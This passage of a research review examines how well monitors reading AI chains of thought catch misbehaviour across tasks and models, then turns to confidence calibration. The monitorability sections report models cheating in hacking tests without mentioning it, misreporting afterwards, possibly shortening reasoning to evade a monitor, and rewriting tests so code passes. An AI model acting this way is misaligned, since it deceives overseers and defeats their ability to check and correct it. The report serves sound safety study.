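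OpenAI says the improvement is real on Patient Opinion and on GPQA Encoded, which uses hard science questions. On both, Astra's final answers cite the added information more often than Sol's do. On Patient Opinion, the influence of that information is therefore harder to find in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, but easier to find in its answers.

When the monitor reads the full context, Astra's score is generally lower than Sol's, both at short output lengths and at the very longest. On average, Astra's higher scores on answers don't make up for its lower scores on reasoning. This comparison matters most for Astra's deployment because OpenAI uses the full-context scope in production, so the higher action-only scores are only slightly reassuring.

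### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

In the tests so far, the evaluators decided in advance which influence or misbehaviour the monitor should look for. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead studied cheating that arose without prompting in its own cybersecurity tests. The models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while staying within set rules.

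An automated monitor checked the models' reasoning and actions for breaches of those rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system other than the target. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action itself, because it decides before each action how much to reason. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

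Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The monitor may also have missed some cheating, especially where neither the reasoning nor the actions looked suspicious, so the true share of silent cheating could be higher than the share AISI saw.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* cites work from 2025 in which monitors that read the chain of thought reliably caught frontier models exploiting flaws in coding tasks. Cheating therefore appears easier to detect in coding than in hacking, but the models and monitors also differed, so the task may not be the reason.

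Results also vary within cybersecurity. The Astra system card includes a separate set of simulated hacking challenges that AISI ran. When the rules did not say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its chain of thought every time, though it still often went past them. The chain of thought in these runs therefore contained information a monitor could use.

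### Is Astra hiding its reasoning or just writing less?

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to shorter, less informative chains of thought. By its explanation, Astra has less need to write down its reasoning and is less likely to do so. OpenAI also says that Astra's milder wording on the coding tasks is not necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

Some commentators dispute this, arguing that the decline is concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason to hide its thoughts, such as Destructive Actions, ShadeArena and the health queries. They include the health queries because they think some thoughts that help with a medical question could look improper when written down, even if the final answer is fine.

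One of OpenAI's findings somewhat supports this reading. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten the text disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result.

Comparing the models at equal lengths can't rule out concealment either, because a model may conceal by writing less. Suppose Astra normally writes 1,000 words of reasoning but usually only 100 when it is about to leak a file. Its few leaks with 1,000 words of reasoning might be as easy to spot as Sol's, so there would be no gap at that length. Most of its leaks would still be in the short runs, where the monitor has little to read.

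Other results fit OpenAI's account better. At medium effort, Astra's scores were lower in almost all environments, whereas selective hiding should lower them mainly where the reasoning is incriminating. The Patient Opinion result is even harder to explain as an attempt to hide the influence of the patient's opinion, because Astra cited that opinion in its answer more often than its predecessor did.

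That argument covers only one of the two tests on which the gap persists. The published results don't settle the question for the other, Destructive Actions. Many of the environments OpenAI discusses involve a lapse, and it plots only those with enough usable results for both models, which leaves few tasks without a lapse for comparison.

A better test would use two versions of the same task, such as a coding problem with and without a forbidden shortcut, and run both models on each version at the same reasoning effort. If Astra cut its reasoning much more than Sol did, and only when it took the shortcut, the evidence for concealment would be much stronger.

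A company that relies on the monitor would need a different remedy for each explanation. If Astra is generally brief, a higher effort setting should recover much of the missing evidence, since the gap with Sol narrows as the chains of thought get longer. If Astra is brief only when it is hiding something, a higher setting may help least on the tasks where the company most needs to see the reasoning, and the company would have to rely more on monitoring Astra's actions.

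## Why does a model reveal more of its reasoning on some tasks?

A model has to write out its reasoning when a task is too hard to do any other way. On easier tasks, it may still do so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues call the first cause necessity and the second propensity. Together they explain much of why one model is easier to monitor on some tasks than on others, and why two models can differ on the same task.

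If someone asks the company's assistant to convert a dose from milligrams to millilitres, it can answer immediately, so any working it shows is optional. If a programmer asks it to find an error caused by the way six files interact, it probably can't answer immediately, and some of the work has to appear in its chain of thought.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into the text

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the calculation goes up through a fixed stack of layers. A higher layer can use anything that lower layers computed, for this token or earlier ones. A result can return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it as a token, which then becomes part of the model's input.

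The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, with each step using the result of the one before. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer performs one step. If the model answers immediately, it can perform at most 60 steps in sequence. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, the limit rises to 101 × 60, or 6,060. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because the model processes the extra text in parallel with the rest.

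Korbak and colleagues propose the "externalised reasoning property", which holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second describes only a tendency that models pick up by learning from human writing, and it could fade. When testing GPT-6 Astra, AISI could generally follow the raw reasoning. But the style was more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to OpenAI's system card, and phrases with no clear meaning were more frequent. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible late in a long job.

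The need to reason in writing extends only to the reasoning that a task requires. Repairing a program may take a lot of thought, while rewriting a test so that the broken program passes may take one short edit. The chain of thought could then be full of reasoning about the repair and contain nothing about the edit. Korbak and colleagues warn that, even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning may be harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. The difficulty of the misbehaviour therefore matters to a monitor, and it can be very different from the difficulty of the task.

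They expect many of the most severe harms to need extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's systems. But they leave open whether the most serious harms in general need it. Some clearly don't, since a model can recommend a dangerous dose without any reasoning.

To catch easy misbehaviour, a monitor depends on the model's habit of thinking out loud. There is reason to expect some candour, because developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, so training puts little pressure on models to make the chain of thought look good. Models have written remarks as blunt as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. But this habit is less dependable than the need to reason in writing on hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a penalty on long reasoning could weaken the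 habit, as could a model's awareness that someone reads the text. In 2025 they could not say how much of the monitorability seen until then came from necessity and how much from habit.

### Hints that take work to use

In 2025 Emmons and colleagues tried to separate the two on Google's Gemini models. They took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and added hints towards a particular answer. A simple hint gives the answer directly, for instance in a tag that looks like part of an answer key. A complex hint requires the model to work the answer out. One such hint numbers the options A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. Dividing their sum, 26, by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

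The Gemini models often used simple hints without mentioning them. When the hint was complex, they gave its answer hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did follow it, they wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. For each model, Dhoot chose 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, and the hints pointed to wrong answers. This selection removes cases in which a model takes the hint only because it can't answer the question. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it roughly halved the rate at which the model followed complex hints. The main measure was

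unacknowledged use = share of runs that follow the hint without mentioning it − share of runs that give the same answer with no hint

On simple hints, this ranged from +0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to +0.38 for GPT-5.5. The hint therefore led GPT-5.5 to give the wrong answer without acknowledging the hint in about 38 more of every 100 runs. On complex hints, the highest value was +0.05, for Qwen3-32B. With only 60 questions per model, values as small as +0.03 or +0.05 may be due to chance, but +0.38 is clearly not.

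The drop from simple to complex hints is what we would expect if models have to write out their reasoning when a task requires it, but the models mostly ignored the complex hints, so they had few chances to hide one. Dhoot notes that they may have been unable to work out the complex hints, or less inclined to use them because doing so took effort. Inability now seems unlikely, because in a further experiment nearly every model could solve nearly every hint when free to reason.

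A model can reveal its use of a complex hint by writing out the calculation, but it can reveal its use of a simple hint only by stating that it used it. The automated judge in Dhoot's study therefore counted a simple hint as mentioned if the response attributed the answer to the hint, and a complex hint as mentioned if the response showed the working. Part of the drop may therefore come from this difference in what counted as a mention.

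### Whether a model needs its chain of thought depends on the task and the model

The rate of unacknowledged use also depends on both how often a model follows a hint and how often it fails to mention the hint when it does. A monitor should track these separately. Suppose one model follows a hint in 60% of runs and fails to mention it in a quarter of those, while another follows it in 20% of runs and fails to mention it in three quarters of those. Both use the hint without acknowledging it in 15% of all runs, but a monitor would catch most of the first model's uses of the hint and few of the second's.

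Real models differ in this way too. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but its rate of not mentioning them was average. GPT-5.5 followed them at a moderate rate and most often didn't mention them. Dhoot thinks the more plausible future danger is a model that rarely misbehaves but seldom reveals it when it does.

To find out when models need their chain of thought, Dhoot then wrote five families of complex hints, each at three levels of difficulty, and calculated for every model

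decode-necessity = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

If a model solves a type of hint 95% of the time with written reasoning and 25% of the time without it, the decode-necessity is 0.7, the difference between the two rates. The model needs to write out its reasoning to solve most of these hints. If it solves 95% either way, the decode-necessity is zero.

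Whether a model needs a chain of thought depends on both the task and the model. Almost all the models could solve short deductive puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed their chains of thought. Most models needed to write out the multiplication of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A company therefore can't assume that what it finds for one model on a task will hold for every other model.

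Apparent difficulty was also a poor guide. Within a family, accuracy without reasoning barely changed from the easiest level to the hardest. For multiplication, this may be partly because the hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by 4. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so longer numbers are no harder for a model that uses this shortcut.

Necessity isn't the whole explanation, because models often wrote out calculations that they could have done silently. For every combination of model and task, they failed to mention the hint in fewer than 30% of the runs in which they followed it. If necessity were the only factor, they would have left out their reasoning most often where they didn't need it, but there was little or no correlation between omission and decode-necessity.

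This is good for monitoring today's models, but it means that much of their visible reasoning comes from habit. Dhoot suspects that post-training, when a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text, may reinforce the habit. Dhoot also warns that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

### How much can a model do without visible reasoning?

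Even if today's models need to write out their reasoning to do a task, the next model may not. AISI measures how much a model can do without written reasoning by its no-CoT time horizon. This is an estimate of how long people would need for the competition mathematics problems that the model, working without written reasoning, gets right half the time. According to the system card, the horizon was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

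Without written reasoning, Sol therefore usually fails on a problem that takes a strong student ten minutes, but Astra often solves it. If both models show their working on such a problem, Sol probably needs the written reasoning to solve it, whereas Astra probably writes it out because it usually does so. The boundary is gradual, since a model fails on some problems shorter than its 50% horizon and solves some longer ones.

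AISI published further results in December. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, gives a horizon of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model tested earlier. The estimate for Astra is higher than in September, but the gap between Astra and the earlier models is slightly smaller, at about seven times instead of nine.

The best evidence from tasks other than mathematics points the same way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks and estimates a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Leaving out the tests that no longer distinguish easy questions from hard ones gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tests on which Astra did best. A few months earlier, using data up to April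 2026, the same researchers' median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups. The limit on sequential steps should make writing most necessary on these tasks. OpenAI saw a similar expansion when it prevented Astra from reasoning, including on tasks that require an immediate number, where the model has nowhere else to put its working. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, which makes it hard for them to measure how much Astra needs its chain of thought on their own tasks.

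*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's technical report from December, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to the accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), this conclusion is based on tests that AISI runs before models are released.

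### Why the boundary moves

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces much of the change to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. One plausible reason is that predicting the next word often means working something out first, such as the result of a sum that the text is about to state.

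draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two, and calls on all frontier developers to publish both figures for their models. If the correlation holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will keep moving tasks from necessity to habit, even if no developer intends it.

Architecture can have the same effect. OpenAI reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. According to a press report cited by draganover, Astra is a looped Transformer, like the small Ouro models in the previous section. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example passed through its layers four times, it could perform 240 sequential steps instead of 60 before its first token, so fewer tasks would reach the limit.

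AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, describes text-based reasoning as a feature of today's systems that could change. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that think in text. If they do, the necessity argument will no longer apply.

For now, it still seems to hold on long problems. In adversarial tests, OpenAI told the models to hide what they were doing. Astra escaped notice more often than Sol, but the evidence suggests that Astra still can't hide reasoning that a task requires.

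### Trading model size for reasoning effort

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's evaluation suite, found that developers can recover some monitorability by making a model reason for longer, or by replacing it with a smaller model run at higher reasoning effort.

The need to write out reasoning would explain why the smaller model is easier to monitor. A smaller model can usually do less in a single pass through its layers, so to reach the same answer it has to write out steps that a larger model can leave unwritten.

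The amount of extra computation depends on how much more the smaller model writes. Suppose a large model solves a problem with 500 tokens of reasoning at 10 units of computation each, and a small one needs 8,000 tokens at 1 unit each. The small model uses 8,000 units instead of 5,000, and the monitor needs more computation too because it has 16 times as much text to read. The company might accept that for changes to its payment software but not for routine questions about formatting. It also can't make this trade on tasks that the small model can't do at any effort setting.

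Extra text does not help on every task, as the health test with a patient's opinion showed. Raising the effort setting is most promising when a task has more steps than the model can perform without writing them out, and the misbehaviour would be among those steps.

There is also commercial pressure in the other direction. Shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster, which gives developers a reason to penalise length.

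### Training can strengthen or weaken the habit

How much of its reasoning a model usually reveals depends on its training, and the effects of training on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and reward only correct answers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some researchers have reported that monitorability improves early in this training even though it isn't rewarded.

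*Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested that observation across several model families and training domains and found that it doesn't always hold. Whether monitorability improved depended strongly on the training data, and the diversity of the data was critical. A developer who sees an improvement after training on one mix of problems therefore can't assume that another mix will produce it. Differences in training data can also lead two models of similar ability to differ in monitorability.

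A developer can also train for the habit directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time and B half the time, so that H(Y) is one bit. If its chain of thought always reveals which answer is coming, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the mutual information is one bit. If the model writes the same text before either answer, the mutual information is zero.

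They tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor in different ways, one of them through training that compressed the reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. On models that had not become harder to monitor, the method made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. The method needs no monitor during training, which matters because a model that learns to satisfy a monitor may learn only to look harmless.

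But predicting an answer is easier than explaining it. In the earlier medicine question, a chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the pharmacist still predicts B perfectly, so it would earn the full reward even if the pharmacist's preference had decided the answer. The improvements in the tests suggest that the method does more than the reward requires, but a developer would still need an intervention evaluation to check whether the model had become more open about what influenced it.

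### Can a model control what its chain of thought says?

Necessity should also limit CoT controllability. A model that needs the text as working memory isn't free to fill it with something else.

Measurements fit this expectation. In OpenAI's March 2026 tests of 13 reasoning models, control fell quickly as the models reasoned for longer. It was somewhat higher in larger models, though the effect levelled off. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found in its December tests that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Harder problems usually take longer reasoning, so control should tend to be weaker on them too, although length and difficulty are hard to separate.

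Because length matters so much, OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compliance was as follows:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Chains of thought of similar length don't necessarily come from similar problems. Astra usually writes less than Sol at the same effort setting, so its chains of thought in this length range probably come from harder questions or higher effort settings. This difference makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain an increase of 45 percentage points.

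The increase was consistent across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction, which is evidence for a large model effect. If the increase had come mainly from an interaction between model and task, it should have been large on some sets of questions and small or absent on others. AISI's test supports this reading. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both scores were much higher than in OpenAI's test, but the gap was again 45 points. The similar size of the gap may be a coincidence, since the tests differ, but Astra scored higher in both.

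CoT controllability therefore looks more like a property of the model than monitorability does. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because all three sets consist of exam-style questions, which resemble each other much more than the eight monitorability tasks in the previous section do. OpenAI says that results on these sets are highly correlated with results on its full suite, which also includes coding and software tool use. The average on exam questions is thus a useful guide to the average on the suite, but Astra may still have a different degree of control when it repairs a program.

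OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control rose so much. It rose especially during reinforcement learning, whereas in the March tests more post-training was associated with less control. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the increase. It found that the increase correlates with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. A model may gain control over the text as it stops needing it, but a correlation can't show which change causes the other, or whether something else causes both. In its November study, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase CoT controllability.

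### Does more control mean less monitorability?

Van Deventer and colleagues found that only skill at leaving things out sometimes goes with lower monitorability. The direction of the link also depended on the evaluation, so we can't conclude that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable because Astra can control it better.

Skill at adding material to reasoning is less worrying than skill at leaving it out, plausibly because adding material doesn't require a model to remove any of the evidence a monitor needs. A model that reliably adds a required word is following instructions well, and may also be careful to set out its steps. A model that can leave out a topic on request could use that ability to remove the evidence the monitor needs.

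A single compliance rate that averages over many types of instruction therefore mixes worrying skills with harmless ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of instructions to add something and to leave something out. One model follows 70% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both follow 40% overall, but the second model is more concerning because it is better at leaving things out. Astra's increase appeared in all eight types of instruction, so it isn't confined to the harmless ones. AISI's December test is more directly relevant because it asked models to leave out specified content.

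Even that test measures whether models can leave things out when told to, not how often they do so unprompted. OpenAI likewise describes both CoT controllability and the ability to work without visible reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A company that wants to know whether a monitor would catch the assistant rewriting tests can use both measures as early warnings, but it still has to run the monitor on coding tasks where the assistant sometimes rewrites tests.

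## How does a model's calibration change from task to task?

Someone who asks the company's assistant whether two medicines are safe together usually reads only the answer and perhaps a stated confidence, such as 80%, and not the chain of thought. That number is useful only if answers given with 80% confidence are right as often for medicines as for the assistant's other work.

### How pooling tasks hides error

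The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and confₘ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.15 means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

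Suppose the assistant gives 80% as its confidence on each of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 95 of the easy ones and 65 of the hard ones right. It is right on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, so its ECE over the whole set is 0, but its ECE on each task separately is 0.15. If the company let the assistant answer alone whenever its confidence was at least 80%, people with hard questions would get a wrong answer 35% of the time instead of the expected 20%.

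In each bin, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the tasks' gaps, so positive and negative gaps offset each other. As long as the bins stay the same, pooled ECE can be lower than the average of the tasks' ECEs but never higher. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one task is poorly calibrated, but tasks can be poorly calibrated even when pooled ECE is low.

Errors in confidence can cancel out even within a single topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to questions about computer security. They looked at answers that a separate predictor, already calibrated by topic, had given 70% to 80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But when the model had considered several plausible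 answers in its chain of thought, only 50.0% of its answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The two groups contained only about 34 and 53 answers, but a 40-point gap is too large to be chance.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer answers in each bin, which can raise ECE. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as an error, including gaps due to chance, and those tend to be larger in small bins. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about ten points on average. A well-calibrated model can therefore look badly calibrated on a task with few test questions.

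### Overconfident on hard tasks, underconfident on easy ones

The pooling example is realistic, because models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Across all sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on the hard sets, and most models were underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

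The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact numbers don't describe today's best systems, but they show clearly how task and model interact. These are the results for two of the stronger ones on five of the sets:

| Questions | o3 confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 ECE | Gemini 2.5 Pro confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 83% | 86% | 0.04 | 99% | 85% | 0.15 |
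| Logic puzzles | 82% | 97% | 0.15 | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |
| Science | 83% | 98% | 0.15 | 95% | 98% | 0.03 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 98% | 0.22 | 93% | 99% | 0.07 |
| Judging a supplied answer | 54% | 52% | 0.02 | 60% | 52% | 0.11 |

OpenAI's o3 is better calibrated on trivia and on judging supplied answers, and Gemini is better on the other three sets. This is the strong pattern from the start of the report, in which the ranking of the models changes with the task. The table suggests that this is because each model is well calibrated mainly where its accuracy matches its usual level of confidence. On trivia, logic and science, o3 was about 82% or 83% sure, although its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. Gemini was at least 93% sure on the first four sets.

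How hard a task is also depends on the model. The logic puzzles, which come from a law school admission test, were easy for o3 and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 45% of them right, with an average confidence of 71%. GPT-4o got 36% right with 86% confidence, which gave it an ECE of 0.50, though its ECE on the science questions was only 0.05. We therefore can't assume that every model will be overconfident on a task labeled "hard".

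Part of the hard–easy effect is arithmetic. A model that gets 98% of its answers right can be overconfident by at most two percentage points, and it is underconfident if its average confidence is below 98%. The question sets also differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval. The model gets a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability, so evaluators can score every guess exactly.

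When a guess had to fall within one year of the correct answer, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the real probability did.

Some models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions much better than others. The researchers measured how much overconfidence rises as questions get harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should and 1 means, roughly, that it doesn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.05 and Claude Haiku 3 scored 1.00. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the other six.

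Some of that advantage may come from memory. An automated judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from the life tables in about 71% of their answers. The hard–easy effect remained after the suspect answers were removed, but this left very few answers from those two models, so their good calibration may not extend to questions whose answers they haven't seen.

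Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. By this account, a company should expect its assistant to be most overconfident on the tasks where it fails most often.

### Putting someone else's probabilities into words

An assistant may also have to explain another system's forecast, such as a program's estimate of a patient's risk, in words that match the numbers it was given. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. They gave each model 100 numbers representing a forecast and had it pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".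 The two can vary independently. For example, estimates clustered tightly around 30% imply the same likelihood as estimates scattered widely around it, but less uncertainty.

The score, which is a different measure from ECE, runs from 0 to 1. It measures how well the order of the chosen phrases matches the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses. From the same forecasts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty. No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Stating the key statistics in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words, not doing the calculation.

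The uncertainty scores are probably too harsh. Even the most uncertain forecasts in the test were fairly precise, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points at most, so a sensible reader might never call one "completely uncertain". The scoring still penalizes a model for not using that phrase. The scores also depend on how the researchers define uncertainty. When they used the variance of the forecast instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and three other models also passed 0.40. The gap between the two tasks shrank but was still large.

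The researchers also kept the numbers the same but changed the story around them to one about floods, cancer, a drug reaction, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. Most models' scores changed with the story, but not in a consistent direction, and scores on high-stakes stories were not systematically better or worse than on the others. GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed. So for most of these models, a test on flood forecasts would not show how well they describe the risk of cancer, even when the numbers are identical.

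### How to repair calibration

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, z, and turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, the temperature τ, before that step:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose the model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, which are odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, so the model's confidence falls to 75%. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the model's confidence best fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the options, so its accuracy stays the same.

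Platt scaling does something similar but can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises. Neither needs much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 marked answers were enough to improve calibration substantially on mathematics problems. With a full calibration set, isotonic regression cut one estimate's ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set from 0.62 to 0.06.

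But none of these methods takes into account which task an answer belongs to. In the pooling example, they would have to replace every 80% with the same number, which can't match both 95% and 65%. They would leave the 80% unchanged, because the pooled data already look perfectly calibrated.

### Does a repair carry over to another task?

Often it doesn't. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four open models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on general question-answering data or on questions of the same kind as the test. The ECEs were as follows:

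| Model | No repair | Temperature from other data | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for two models and better for two. OLMo was the only model for which it worked about as well as a temperature fitted on similar questions.

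Ma and colleagues' results help explain when a repair fitted on one task works on another. They fitted repairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on GSMHard, a harder set, then applied each repair to the other set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the isotonic repair fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but the one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

Before any repair, the model was overconfident by about 17 points on the easy problems and 62 on the hard ones. Lowering its confidence by 17 points would help on the hard problems, though not enough, while lowering it by 62 would leave the model underconfident by 45 on the easy ones. As a rough rule, a repair fitted on one task helps on another if it moves confidence in the right direction and by less than twice the amount needed. The rule isn't exact, because a repair changes some confidence levels more than others.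 With temperature scaling, for example, Qwen3-4B's repair from the hard set slightly improved its calibration on the easy one.

The same rule explains a clear success. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three question sets: academic multiple choice, reading comprehension and questions about common misconceptions. A language model then rewrote answers with hedging phrases, such as "probably", to match the corrected confidence. On average across five models, every repair reduced calibration error on every set, including those it had not been fitted on.

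The borrowed repair did better than the set's own in one case, where confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed in meaning. The repair from the misconception questions cut the error on the academic questions by 62%, while the academic questions' own repair cut it by 50%. Yeh and colleagues explain that a set with a weak bias produces a weak correction, so a stronger correction from another set can work better if both sets are biased in the same direction. One limitation of the evidence is that three language models, rather than human readers, judged how confident each answer sounded.

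The hard–easy effect makes that condition difficult to meet. A correction fitted on hard tasks, where the model is overconfident, will also lower its confidence on easy tasks, where it may already be underconfident.

### Do trained confidence estimates carry over better?

Some researchers train a model to be better calibrated, or train a second model to estimate the first one's chance of being right. Jin and colleagues took the first approach, with training that discourages the model from putting almost all its probability on one answer. Training on the general data lowered ECE on the multiple-choice questions for all four models, including the two that the borrowed temperature had made worse. But it also reduced accuracy. Mistral's fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a drop that many companies would find too large.

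Separate estimators give mixed results when the task changes. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, where its lead over other methods grew. But in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), the training method that did best on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that estimators that read a model's internal activity transferred between datasets that require similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

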